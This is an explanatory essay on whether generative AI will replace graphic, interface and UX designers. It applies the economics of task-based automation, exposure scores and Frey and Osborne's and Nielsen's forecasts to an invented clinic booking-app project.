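# Will AI replace human designers? The task-based argument applied to creative and UX work

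## The question, the argument and the work designers do

Graphic designers lay out logos, packaging and pages. Interface designers draw the screens and menus of websites and apps. User-experience (UX) designers study the people who use a product, decide how it should work for them and test it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code from a request in ordinary language, can now do some of the work in all three jobs. Designers and their employers have argued for several years about how far that will go. A common reply is that designers are safe because AI cannot do some of the things they do.

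The task-based argument borrows from the economics of automation, where economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, or units of work, such as interviewing a user or drawing a screen. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do. Economists ask which tasks machines will take over and what then happens to the workers.

People use the word "replace" for at least four outcomes. The occupation might disappear, so that nobody earns a living by designing. Fewer people might work as designers. About as many people might design for less money. Or people in other jobs might do the work, as when a developer or a marketing manager uses an AI tool to draw the screens and the company never hires a designer.

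Any of these can happen without the others. An occupation could lose half its members and still exist, for example. There is already some evidence that design work is passing to people in other jobs. McSaveney (2026), in *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask*, reports a survey by Figma, the company behind the main interface-design program, in which the share of developers who do design work rose from 44% to 60%. Figma sells to both groups and has an interest in the finding, and the figure does not measure how much design each developer does. Designers are also moving into development, with the share who take part in it doubling to 41% in a year.

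### What designers do

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation and scores their importance. It lists nineteen for *Graphic Designers*. The highest-scoring are making layouts on a computer (93), reviewing final layouts (91), and choosing the size and arrangement of pictures and type (90). Conferring with clients scores 82 and researching the target audience 81, while writing copy is near the bottom at 46. Production tasks rank highest, but even the most visual of the design occupations includes a fair amount of talking to people and finding things out.

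Some tasks on this list are old. For graphic designers, it still includes marking up and pasting layouts for the printer and photographing them with a camera, work that computers largely took over decades ago. The occupation continued after that change, and O\*NET reports 265,900 graphic designers in the United States in 2024.

O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists both "UI Designer" (UI is user interface) and "UX Designer" under "Web and Digital Interface Designers", an occupation with 128,900 workers and much higher pay than graphic design. The thirty tasks in O\*NET's *Web and Digital Interface Designers* include writing code, checking links and registering sites with search engines. They also include conducting user research, making and testing prototypes, and conferring with management to set priorities and resolve conflicts. The list has no importance scores yet, so it doesn't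 show which of these tasks are central to the job.

The title "product designer" is misleading when looking up statistics. In software companies it usually means someone who does both interface and UX design for one product. O\*NET puts product designers under *Commercial and Industrial Designers*, who work on manufactured goods such as cars, home appliances and toys, and it lists even "Digital Product Designer" there.

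In the American list, user research is a task within the interface designer's job, but elsewhere it is a job of its own. *Updating design skills in the Government Digital and Data Capability Framework* (2024), a UK government blog post, lists user researcher alongside service, interaction, graphic and content designer. *What is a user researcher?*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, explains that these researchers plan and carry out studies with users, usually in a team with a product manager, a content designer, an interaction designer and a developer. Smaller employers cannot afford to divide the work this way. MeasuringU's *How Have UX Job Titles Changed in the Last 15 Years?* discusses a survey that began letting people select several jobs at once. The suspected reason is that many people are both designers and researchers, especially at smaller companies.

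Which tasks make up "a designer's job" therefore depends a good deal on who the employer is. An invented example helps to keep the tasks apart. A clinic wants its patients to book appointments in an app instead of by telephone, and somebody has to do ten things:

1. Interview patients about how they book now and what goes wrong.
2. Analyse the interviews.
3. Define the problem. Perhaps patients miss appointments because they can only change them by phone, in working hours.
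4. Sketch the flow, that is, the order of steps from opening the app to a confirmed appointment.
5. Draw the screens.
6. Write the text on them.
7. Build a prototype, a working model that patients can tap through.
8. Test it with patients.
9. Settle trade-offs with clinic staff. The receptionists want a reason for every visit; patients would rather not type one.
10. Approve the release.

In a large public service, the user researcher would do the interviews, analysis and testing, the content designer would write the text, and the interaction designer would do the flow, screens and prototype. A freelancer might do the first nine tasks alone. The ninth is easy to overlook because it leaves nothing to put in a portfolio, yet designers often complain about it. Budd (2026), in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design*, places design between product managers, who frame the problem, and engineers,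 who decide what is affordable. Much of the work is therefore arguing for a change, using research clips, support tickets and prototypes. "Nobody needs more screens", he writes. The tenth task has no clear counterpart among O\*NET's thirty, and at many clinics a manager would approve the release today, with or without AI.

### AI inside the design program

Figma was the most used design tool among the 1,478 "designers and builders" who answered the survey in UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026), and an AI product came second. In March 2026 Figma opened its files to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools on their own to carry out tasks with many steps. According to Design Compass' *AI agent working directly on Figma Canvas* (2026), the agents that can create and change components in a Figma file include Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.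 A team can also give the agent a written file of its design rules and the order in which it works.

Such an agent reads the structure of the file, draws or alters elements, takes a screenshot to check the result, and repeats the process. It produces an ordinary Figma file, with layers and reusable parts that a person can go on editing, whereas an image generator would produce a flat picture. Figma later added its own agent, which, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant*, generates and edits designs from plain-language requests. As McSaveney notes, this agent left its trial phase on 6 October 2026, and Figma has charged for it since then.

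At the clinic, these agents are most relevant to the screens, the text and the prototype. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 84 design jobs inside Figma, but each agent began with a brief that already specified the required screens, their content and the links between them. Someone had therefore already done the equivalent of all or most of the clinic's first four tasks.

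### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for designers' safety needs five premises:

1. A design job is a bundle of tasks.
2. AI cannot do some of those tasks.
3. The tasks that AI cannot do are necessary to the product, and they gain value when machines do the rest.
4. Designers will be the ones who do them.
5. Demand for design grows enough to keep designers employed.

Therefore AI will not replace designers.

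If an agent draws the clinic's screens, writes the text and builds the prototype, and premises 1 and 2 are true, a person still has some work to do, such as talking to patients and settling the disagreement about the reason for the visit. Under premise 3, the clinic cannot skip this work. An app with attractive screens solves the wrong problem if patients still have to phone to change an appointment, and once screens cost almost nothing, the clinic is mostly paying for someone to choose the right problem. McSaveney makes the same point about websites, arguing that a plausible mock-up of a homepage now costs almost nothing but working out what the homepage is for costs as much as ever.

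None of this yet shows that a designer is needed. The practice manager already knows the patients and the receptionists, and might run the whole project with an agent to draw the screens. Premise 4 rules that out. Premise 5 concerns the amount of work. If an app used to take a designer six weeks and now takes two, designers keep the same hours only if clients order three times as many apps or ask for much more work on each.

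Economists also score occupations for "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do. These scores can help assess the first two premises at most. They cannot show who will do the remaining tasks or how much design people will buy.

How much of the argument a designer needs depends on which kind of replacement worries them. For the occupation to survive, designers must keep at least a few necessary tasks, which requires only the first four premises. Someone who fears that the profession will shrink also needs premise 5, the claim that those tasks become more valuable. Premise 4 matters most to someone who fears that developers will take over the work. If the remaining tasks do become more valuable, designers might earn more, but the gain could also go to clients as lower prices or to software companies as fees. None of the premises settles who gets the gain, so a designer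 could accept all five and still expect a pay cut.

Practitioners seldom set out all five. Tushar Deshmukh, a UX trainer with 25 years in the field, gives a typical version in UX Magazine. He writes that the fear of replacement "conflates tasks with roles". He accepts that AI can draft wireframes (bare outlines of screens), short interface text and user flows. He sees the designer's role as finding the problem worth solving, bringing colleagues to agree on a direction, and noticing when a design looks right but is wrong for its users. He counts ethical judgement among these skills and writes: "They cannot be automated. And their value only increases".

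Deshmukh plainly states premise 2 and the second half of premise 3, but only half of premise 1. Deshmukh calls the wireframe a task but the judgement a "professional competence", as though judgement were outside the bundle of tasks. O\*NET lists conferring with management to resolve conflicts and choose solutions as one of thirty tasks, alongside checking links. Putting judgement outside the bundle comes close to making it safe by definition, so that nobody has to ask whether a machine could do it.

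Deshmukh never states premise 4, but he assumes it when he imagines a researcher whom AI has spared three hours of transcription, and who therefore has "three more hours to do the work that only they can do". He also warns companies that if they cut their designers, nobody will be left to do the human work, but he does not consider that a product manager might do it. He does not address premise 5. The researcher's employer could use the three hours for deeper interpretation or pay for three fewer hours, depending on how much more research it wants. The closest he comes is to blame the 2024 slump in UX hiring on a post-pandemic correction, which is a claim about the past.

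*Will AI Replace UX Designers?*, written by a designer at Qt, a company that makes software for building interfaces, gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves out more. It says that AI "is replacing specific tasks inside UX work" and not the designers, and supports this with the designer's own experience over a year. AI now does the brainstorming, the first user flows, the interface text and the quick demos, while the designer decides which direction is worth building and keeps control from refinement to handoff. This is good evidence about one designer's work. It supports the first two premises, the third a little, and the fourth less. The same article recommends a Qt add-on that asks about the product and its setting before any AI draws a screen, and explains that Qt made it for teams of developers who have no UX designer.

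## How economists model automation task by task

The case for designers starts from the premise that a job is a bundle of tasks. Economists adopted this view because older models could not explain what had happened to pay. In those models, new technology made workers more productive, especially educated ones, and raised everyone's wages, though some faster than others. Yet in the United States, the real wages of less educated workers have stagnated or fallen in recent decades while machines and software kept improving. A task-based model can produce that result because a machine can take over some of a worker's tasks, leaving the worker with fewer to be paid for.

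### From programmable rules to relative cost

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks a computer could take over from a worker. Their answer was any task for which a programmer could write explicit rules. They called such tasks routine and all the others nonroutine, and put both into one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is people's routine work, C is computers, N is people's nonroutine work, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income going to nonroutine work. R and C are added because a computer can do a routine task in place of a person. N is multiplied in because output needs both kinds of work. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them. The pay for routine work falls, and an hour of nonroutine work produces more.

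To test this, Autor and colleagues combined the US government's descriptions of occupations with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication. The shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimated that these changes could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. This is good evidence for premise 1. Tasks can disappear from a job while its title stays the same, as paste-up did from graphic design.

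Later economists dropped the sharp line between the two kinds of task. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the change. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's 2011 model has a range of tasks ordered by complexity, and workers of low, middle and high skill each do the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage. In 2018 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo allowed the range to grow, so that machines take over old tasks while people start on new ones. In these models, a task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it more cheaply, whether or not a programmer could write down its rules.

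### The assignment rule

Suppose a worker earns w an hour and finishes a units of a task in that time. Each unit then costs w/a. If a machine costs r an hour to run and finishes m units, each unit costs r/m. The firm gives the task to the machine when

r/m < w/a

If no machine can do the task at all, m is zero and the machine's cost is infinite. Otherwise, a machine can replace the worker even if it is slower and no better, as long as it is cheap enough. People may also keep a task that a machine can do because their wages are low, and if displaced workers accept less pay, some tasks can come back to them.

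The rule compares units of equal usefulness, which makes it harder to apply to generative AI. An AI-drawn screen with a mistake does not count as finished until someone finds and fixes the mistake. In the simplest models, a machine does the whole task alone, but Restrepo (2023) notes in *Automation* that economists can relax this assumption and let machines work alongside people. His examples include spinning machines, which replaced skilled artisans but still needed women and children to tend them.

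At the clinic, the cost of an AI-drawn screen includes the time somebody spends briefing the agent and checking its work. The figures below are invented. A designer earns $60 an hour and needs three hours for a screen. The first screen is a plain list of appointments, and the second is a form where patients type the reason for their visit. For the form, the checker also has to think about privacy, worried patients and people who use screen readers.

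| Cost per screen | Appointment list | Reason-for-visit form |
|---|---|---|
| Designer draws it | $180 | $180 |
| AI fee | $2 | $2 |
| Briefing and checking | $30 (half an hour) | $120 (two hours) |
| Redrawing failures by hand | $36 (one in five) | $72 (two in five) |
| Total with AI | $68 | $194 |

The clinic should give the list to the agent and the form to the designer, although the agent can draw both. The fee hardly matters. If h is the number of hours the screen takes by hand, c the hours of briefing and checking, and p the chance that the designer has to start again, the AI is cheaper when roughly

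c/h + p < 1

The hourly wage cancels out if the checker and the designer earn the same. The sum is about 0.37 for the list and 1.07 for the form. A slightly better model or quicker checking would move the form to the machine as well. So would a lower-paid checker, which is one reason to ask who at the clinic does the checking.

An economist would say that the machine has taken over the task of designing the list, but a designer is still involved. Each screen takes half an hour of briefing and checking, plus a one-in-five chance of three hours' redrawing. That averages 1.1 hours a screen, which cuts the designer's time by 63%.

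The example also shows a weakness in premise 1. The arithmetic works only if somebody can separate the screens from the rest of the project and hand them over. The agents in *FigmaEval* started from a finished brief, and writing one takes time. When a designer works out the problem by drawing, writing the brief may take almost as much work as designing the screen. Such cases do not refute the task model, because the cost of separating tasks can be included in c. But a real project may not divide easily along the task boundaries in a list like O\*NET's.

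### How the tasks combine

A firm also needs to know how much a cheaper or more plentiful task adds to the finished product. Economists usually answer with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For a product with n equally important tasks it is

Y = [(y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ + … + yₙʳ)/n]^(1/r), with r = (λ − 1)/λ

Y is the amount of finished product and y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of each task, measured so that 1 is what one product normally needs. The r here is only shorthand and has nothing to do with the cost of the machine. The important symbol is λ (lambda), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the firm uses λ% more of it relative to the other. (The published models have a continuous range of tasks and so an integral in place of the sum.)

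Suppose AI supplies ten times as much drawing, writing and prototyping for the clinic's app, and the other seven of the ten tasks stay as they were. If λ is 2, output is 2.7 times as large, because extra screens make up for thin research. If λ is 1, the formula becomes a multiplication, as in the 2003 equation, and output doubles. If λ is 0.5, output rises by only 37%. As λ approaches zero, the increase shrinks to nothing, because a clinic gains nothing from ten prototypes if it has tested only one. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, illustrates this last case with a car, where extra welding cannot replace missing brakes.

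Acemoglu and colleagues assume that λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, lies between 0 and 1, so tasks are complements. Nobody has measured λ for design projects, and it probably varies from project to project. Trial and error can replace much of the thinking when a shop wants fifty banner ads, but not when a clinic needs to stop booking patients into the wrong appointments.

When λ is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of the budget, and the other tasks take up a larger share. This helps the people who still do those other tasks. In Restrepo's version of the model, it never fully restores labour's share of revenue at the firm that automates, whatever the value of λ. Those workers' pay can still rise if revenue grows fast enough.

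### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The model separates three effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the gain in work when automation lowers costs and people buy more, because the extra output requires more of the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect is the gain in work when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used these effects to account for changes in American employment.

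For a group of workers who cannot move into other people's tasks, the equations in *Tasks At Work* come to roughly this:

change in pay ≈ (1/λ) × (growth in output − share of tasks lost + share of tasks gained)

All the terms are percentages, output refers to the whole economy, and the formula holds for small changes. If λ is 0.5, a group that loses 4% of its tasks while output grows by 1% sees its pay fall by about 6%. New tasks amounting to 3% of its work would bring its pay back to about where it started. Dividing by a λ below 1 magnifies the net effect, so when displacement outweighs the gains, pay falls further if tasks are complements.

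Output grows more when the machine saves more money. On the appointment list the clinic saves $112 a screen, which it can spend on something else. Suppose instead that the tool cost $150 a screen and needed six minutes of checking. The clinic would still buy it to save $24 a screen, and the designer would lose almost three hours of paid work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they displace people without making anyone much richer. Restrepo shows that a group's real pay falls only if its workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the savings are small. Otherwise, pay can rise.

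Average pay always rises in the basic model, but the displaced group can still lose. The result depends on competitive markets and a plentiful supply of capital. The basic model also has no unemployment, so displaced workers move straight into other work at a lower wage. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, real workers spend time out of work, and their skills may not fit the jobs on offer.

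Augmentation can lower the earnings of the workers it makes more productive. If an AI tool lets designers draw twice as many screens but clients have little use for more, the price of a screen falls. In the model, when tasks are complements and workers cannot move to other tasks, the fall in price outweighs the extra output, and most of the benefit goes to people who do the other tasks.

The effect on a single occupation also depends on how much more customers buy when the price drops. Restrepo thinks economists overrate this when they study the whole economy, because much of what one firm or industry gains comes from others. But designers are asking about their own occupation, so the argument needs premise 5.

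### Robots, pay and new job titles

The best-known test of the displacement effect concerns factory robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas within which people live and commute, between 1990 and 2007. Some zones specialised in industries where robots were improving quickly. The improvement came largely from engineers in Japan and Europe, so a local slump in hiring could not have caused it. Restrepo reports that where these advances led to one more robot per thousand workers, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.4 percentage points and wages fell by 0.8% relative to other areas. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the original paper, estimates smaller overall effects of 0.2 points and 0.42%. It also finds no sign that the most exposed areas were already on a different path before 1990.

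Robots affected employment differently in different countries. In Germany, a study that Restrepo describes found that each extra robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs in a region, much as in America, but total employment held up because young people entering work found jobs in business services. Older workers in a changing trade may do worse than newcomers. When American cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% almost at once. Women who had been operators were 8 percentage points less likely to have a job afterwards, while later cohorts of young women were as likely to be employed as before.

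Firms that automate often grow, but this doesn't necessarily mean that automation creates jobs overall. French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2011 and 2014 increased employment by 10%, partly by taking business from their competitors. A design agency that adopts AI and then hires may be doing the same.

To study pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and birthplace, and estimated how many of each group's tasks automation had taken between 1980 and 2016. In the updated estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues, when a group lost 10% of its tasks, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, lost and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between groups,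 while earlier explanations, in which technology simply makes skilled workers more productive, account for no more than a few percentage points. These figures compare groups, so they do not show whether any particular group became poorer in absolute terms, and the measures of automation are indirect.

The evidence for new tasks comes from job titles. When enough Americans write an unfamiliar occupation on their census form, officials may add it to an index of about 30,000 titles. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index and removed titles that only reworded existing ones. "Airplane designer" appears in 1950, "Circuit layout designer" in 1990 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles were not in the 1940 index. The share is 74% among professionals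 and 46% among production workers.

The 60% figure is approximate. The Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of an occupation's titles are new, a third of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full records for 1940, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. Some jobs also existed before officials listed their titles, as sommeliers did before 2010.

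The same study gives designers reasons not to treat the 60% as a promise of new work. New titles appeared where inventions improved what an occupation produced, as solar panels did for electricians, and where demand grew. Inventions that automated an occupation's tasks did not lead to new titles. Since 1980, new work has gone mostly to highly paid professionals and secondarily to low-paid service workers, with much less in the middle. Automation also seems to have reduced employment more strongly since 1980 than before, while the gains from augmentation have not grown. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly concluded that employment had grown more slowly over three decades because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

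### What partial automation can and cannot show

In most of these studies, machines took over some tasks and left others, and people lost work or pay while their occupations survived. Danish manufacturers that adopted robots, for example, still employed production workers, but within five years the share of the wage bill going to production jobs had fallen by 20%. If AI takes over only some design tasks, that is a reason to expect the occupation to last, but the record on pay and employment is fairly discouraging for people who could not move to other tasks.

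These findings also do not establish that any particular task is beyond machines, because economists build that into the model as an assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do, partly because capital could otherwise do everything in the model. They also describe a machine's productivity as zero in tasks where technology does not "yet" permit it to replace people. The assumption is sensible for studying the past, but citing the model as evidence that designers have such tasks would be circular.

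The data have the same limit, since they record which tasks people were doing in a given period. Autor, Levy and Murnane also qualified their claim in 2003, writing that creativity and complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. They added that a machine need not copy everything a person does. Cash machines took over many of the bank teller's functions without checking signatures or making conversation. An agent might similarly choose between two booking screens by measuring which one more patients finish, without anything a designer would recognise as taste.

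### Exposure scores

Since 2023 the most quoted numbers about AI and jobs have been exposure scores, which apply the task model to the future. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built the best-known set in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by having people, and separately GPT-4, rate the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET. A task counts as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least 50% with no loss of quality. Some versions of the score also count tasks that need extra software built around the model, either in full or by half. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. On the broadest version, web and digital interface designers scored 100% based on the human ratings.

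An occupation with an exposure score of 80% need not lose 80% of its work. Suppose eight of the clinic's ten tasks are exposed and AI halves the time each takes. If all ten tasks take equally long, the designer saves 40% of the hours. If the other two, say interviewing patients and settling trade-offs with the staff, fill half the project, the saving is 25%. The score is the share of tasks exposed, and tasks differ greatly in length. The saving could also exceed 40%, because a task counts as exposed if AI cuts its time by at least half.

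Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure measures assess only whether automation is feasible, and ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens. For example, a hospital's data-protection rules could keep patient interviews away from an AI model for years without changing the task's exposure score.

Earlier scores of this kind were associated with job losses. One set measured how closely the wording of patents matched the tasks in an occupation. Restrepo reports that between 1980 and 2010, employment fell by 20% and wages by 15% in the occupations most exposed to robots, relative to a typical occupation. But that measure was based on inventions that could do the worker's task. A score based only on whether a task would take half the time doesn't distinguish a tool that replaces the designer from one that the designer uses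 to do better work. Autor and colleagues found that these two types of invention tend to arrive in the same occupations and have opposite effects on employment.

The loss of work can also exceed the score. If AI does most of the work in eight of a designer's ten tasks, the other two may be too little to fill a job, and the clinic may give them to the practice manager. The designer would then lose the whole job there, despite a score of 80%.

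## What it means to say that AI cannot do a task

Premise 2 is the claim that AI cannot do some of a designer's tasks. The task model gives it no support, because economists assume from the start that people keep some tasks. Support has to come from what AI systems do and how people respond to them, and it helps to settle first what "cannot" means. Designers use the word for at least five different claims. Suppose one of them says that AI cannot interview the clinic's patients about how they book appointments. That could mean any of these:

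1. AI fails at the task. No model can hold an interview that yields anything useful.
2. AI does the task worse, or at greater cost. A model can hold the interview, but it misses so much that a person is better value.
3. Nobody can cheaply check the result. The interview may have gone well, but the clinic could only find out by having someone interview the same patients again.
4. Law or responsibility requires a person. Privacy rules may keep the model away from patients, or the clinic may need somebody to answer for what happens in the interview.
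5. Customers want a person. Some patients will only talk to one.

The first three claims can be stated in terms of the rough rule for the clinic's screens, c/h + p < 1. Outright failure means that p, the chance of having to start again, is 1, so AI saves no time even if checking takes none. Poor quality means that either p or c, the time spent on briefing and checking, is too high today. If the only way to check a result is to redo the whole task by hand, c equals h, and AI saves no time even if it never makes a mistake.

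A legal requirement that a person do the task overrides the cost comparison. Customers' preferences affect the product's price, not its cost, so a person keeps the task if the extra amount customers will pay for the human version exceeds what the machine saves. AI saved the clinic $112 on the appointment-list screen, and it's hard to imagine patients paying that much more because a person designed it.

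How long a task stays with people depends a good deal on which claim is true. Better models make fewer mistakes, and other software can take over some of the checking. Laws and tastes can change independently of the technology. A parliament could require a human signature on every medical app next year, or patients could decide within months that they prefer an AI interviewer that never hurries them.

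### Sorting the clinic's ten tasks

| Task | Main obstacle to handing it to AI | What could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview patients | Some patients want a person | Patients getting used to AI interviewers |
| 2. Analyse the interviews | Checking: someone has to read the transcripts to see what the AI missed | A good record over many projects |
| 3. Define the problem | Checking: a wrong choice shows up months later, if at all | Hard to say |
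| 4. Sketch the flow | Quality: the AI may not know how the clinic works | Better models and fuller briefs |
| 5. Draw the screens | Cost, on the difficult screens | Better models |
| 6. Write the text | Cost of checking medical and legal wording | Better models |
| 7. Build the prototype | Hardly any: it works or it doesn't | Not needed |
| 8. Test it with patients | Quality: AI observers raise false alarms | Better models |
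| 9. Settle trade-offs with staff | Staff want a person | Staff accepting a machine's proposal |
| 10. Approve the release | Somebody has to answer for it | A change in law or in the clinic's policy |

Others might sort a few of these differently, and most tasks face more than one obstacle. For example, the interviews involve health information, so privacy law also applies. But no row depends on AI being completely unable to do the task. The closest case is the fieldwork a good researcher adds to the interviews, such as sitting near the reception desk for a morning and noticing that the phone always rings while people are queuing. That requires physical presence, or at least a camera and everyone's consent.

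### Polanyi's paradox and how machine learning got round it

Confident statements about what machines cannot do have often been wrong, but for most of the history of computing there was a sound reason for making them. A programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could do it, and people cannot describe the steps of many things they do easily. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "We know more than we can tell". Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, called the resulting limit on computers Polanyi's paradox. His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

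Design involves many such tasks. An experienced designer sees at once that a page is crowded, but would struggle to write a rule for "crowded" that excluded newspapers.

Autor, Levy and Murnane applied the same limit in 2003 when they divided tasks into routine and nonroutine. They counted driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine because nobody could write down how people do them, although most adults can do both. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne pointed out that engineers by then understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks.

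In machine learning, the programmer collects examples with the right answers attached instead of writing the rule, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match. Given enough pages that designers have marked as crowded or not, it will sort new pages reasonably well, even though nobody has defined "crowded." Often nobody can explain how the program does it either, so the knowledge remains tacit. The method requires a supply of examples and a way to score the answers. Frey and Osborne illustrate this with Google Translate, whose engineers could compare its output with United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages.

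Polanyi's paradox still explains why nobody automated page layout in 1990, but it gives no reason to think that a model trained on huge numbers of finished layouts can't produce one. It may give some reason to think that a model can't do the earlier tasks in a project, because designers publish their screens but seldom publish the arguments that led to them. A model therefore has fewer examples of those arguments, such as a team deciding that patients miss appointments because they can only change them by phone.

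### Frey and Osborne's forecast for designers

Frey and Osborne thought in 2013 that, given enough data, engineers could eventually automate almost any task except those that involve handling objects in messy surroundings, social intelligence or creative intelligence. They called these exceptions bottlenecks. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on O\*NET's scores for skills that the bottlenecks involve, such as originality and persuasion.

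The often-quoted 8.2% chance of automation for graphic designers matches the original table, which ranks them 161st of 702 occupations, counting from the safest. The table gives art directors 2.3%, commercial and industrial designers 3.7%, and multimedia artists and animators 1.5%. The researchers judged and labelled only 70 occupations directly, and graphic designers were not among them. The 8.2% is the chance that the whole job can be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", not the share of its tasks at risk.

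Their reason for optimism about creative work is more useful than the number. They defined creativity as producing things that are both new and valuable, and thought novelty was the easier half, since drawing and composing programs had produced it for decades. The obstacle was stating creative values clearly enough to program them. Values differ between cultures and change over time, so people would go on disagreeing about whether a computer had been creative. Their claim was about the difficulty of judging results, and they accepted that creative computers were possible in principle. *Creativity vs. Robots*, a report on the creative economy, quotes two less cautious researchers, who wrote in 2014 that learning machines could outdo the people who designed them in specific contexts.

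Developers could train a model on people's values without anyone having to state them. They had people compare two outputs and say which was better, then trained the model to produce more of what people preferred. A decade after their forecast, Frey and Osborne returned to one of its examples, a computer making a subtle joke, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They had written that this would take a large store of human knowledge and some method of benchmarking the subtlety. "We now have both", they wrote. They therefore revised the limit, holding that AI could now do creative work that recombines existing ideas, but not work that makes conceptual leaps.

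Their example of a leap is *Fountain*, the porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. They ask what prompt Duchamp could have typed to get it, and what a model should optimise for if the goal is something entirely new. They also cite a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

If AI cannot make creative leaps, that protects less design work than it may seem to. Most interface work consists of fitting familiar parts to a particular case. A clinic, for example, wants a booking app that patients recognise as a booking app, not something as unfamiliar as Duchamp's *Fountain*. A designer creating a new visual identity for a museum is more plausibly making a creative leap, and so is one who realises that the clinic doesn't need an app.

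Parts of the reappraisal now look dated. Frey and Osborne doubted that companies could enlarge training data or spend much more on computing, suspected that models were near their upper limit, and expected little further automation from scaling alone. Models have since improved a great deal, and agents now build editable screens in Figma. In 2023 Frey and Osborne also thought much of the creativity lay in prompting and selecting, which kept a person central to the work. An agent that takes a screenshot of the screen it built and corrects the design already does some of that selecting.

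Automation can eliminate a task without a machine that can do it. Electric lamps made the lamplighter's job easier, and then engineers eliminated the job by putting the switches in substations, not by building a robot to climb lampposts. Anyone who had asked whether a machine could do each of the lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. Similarly, if a clinic let patients ask an AI assistant for an appointment, it would need far fewer screens, and how well AI draws a booking form wouldn't matter much.

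Designers' lists of what AI cannot do have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Algorithms* (2023), Cerejo named six skills that AI could not replicate: curiosity, observation, empathy, advocacy, visual communication and collaboration. He wrote that without physical senses AI "cannot think or communicate visually", but he also recommended image generators as tools for visual communication. The other five skills are harder to test because he defines them partly by feelings and consciousness, not just by what the designer produces. Nielsen, in *What AI Can and Cannot Do for UX*, is exasperated by such lists. "Never is a long time", he writes, and AI can already do many of the things listed, such as being creative.

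### Nielsen's forecast and his new theory

Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist who helped make cheap user testing common practice, has gone further than most by attaching dates to his predictions. In *Estimating AI's Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods*, Nielsen (2025) first made five guesses about how quickly AI would improve at different kinds of UX work. He promised to mark them in 2030 and said that four out of five would be a good score. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, Nielsen (2026) marked them early, in November 2026, and gave himself four out of five.

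| UX work | Forecast speed, October 2025 | Nielsen's own grade, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing users and analysing surveys | Fast | Right |
| Running usability sessions and spotting problems | Fast to medium | Right |
| Turning known problems into design solutions | Medium | Wrong: it came first |
| Reviewing a design against usability principles and judging how serious its problems are | Medium to slow | Right |
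| Simulating how users behave in detail | Slow | Right |

The score is probably generous. He forecast rates of improvement, but his evidence for the top two rows consists of one-off comparisons, including 139 AI-led interviews against 24 led by professionals and the video of a single usability session. Measuring a rate requires repeating the same test on newer models, as he himself proposed in 2025. He wanted ten or more experts to review an unpublished prototype, and researchers to run each year's best models on it for at least three years. Nielsen's *UX Roundup* newsletter also gave some contrary evidence on interviews in August 2026, reporting that AI interviewers "mostly failed to probe deeply".

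Nielsen sums up his scorecard by saying he was right "for the wrong reason". In 2025 he had expected AI to be quick at purely language-based tasks and slower at those that required judgement. That doesn't explain why design overtook research. His new theory is that AI masters UX tasks in order of how easy the results are to verify. AI improves just as fast at work that is hard to verify, but it starts later.

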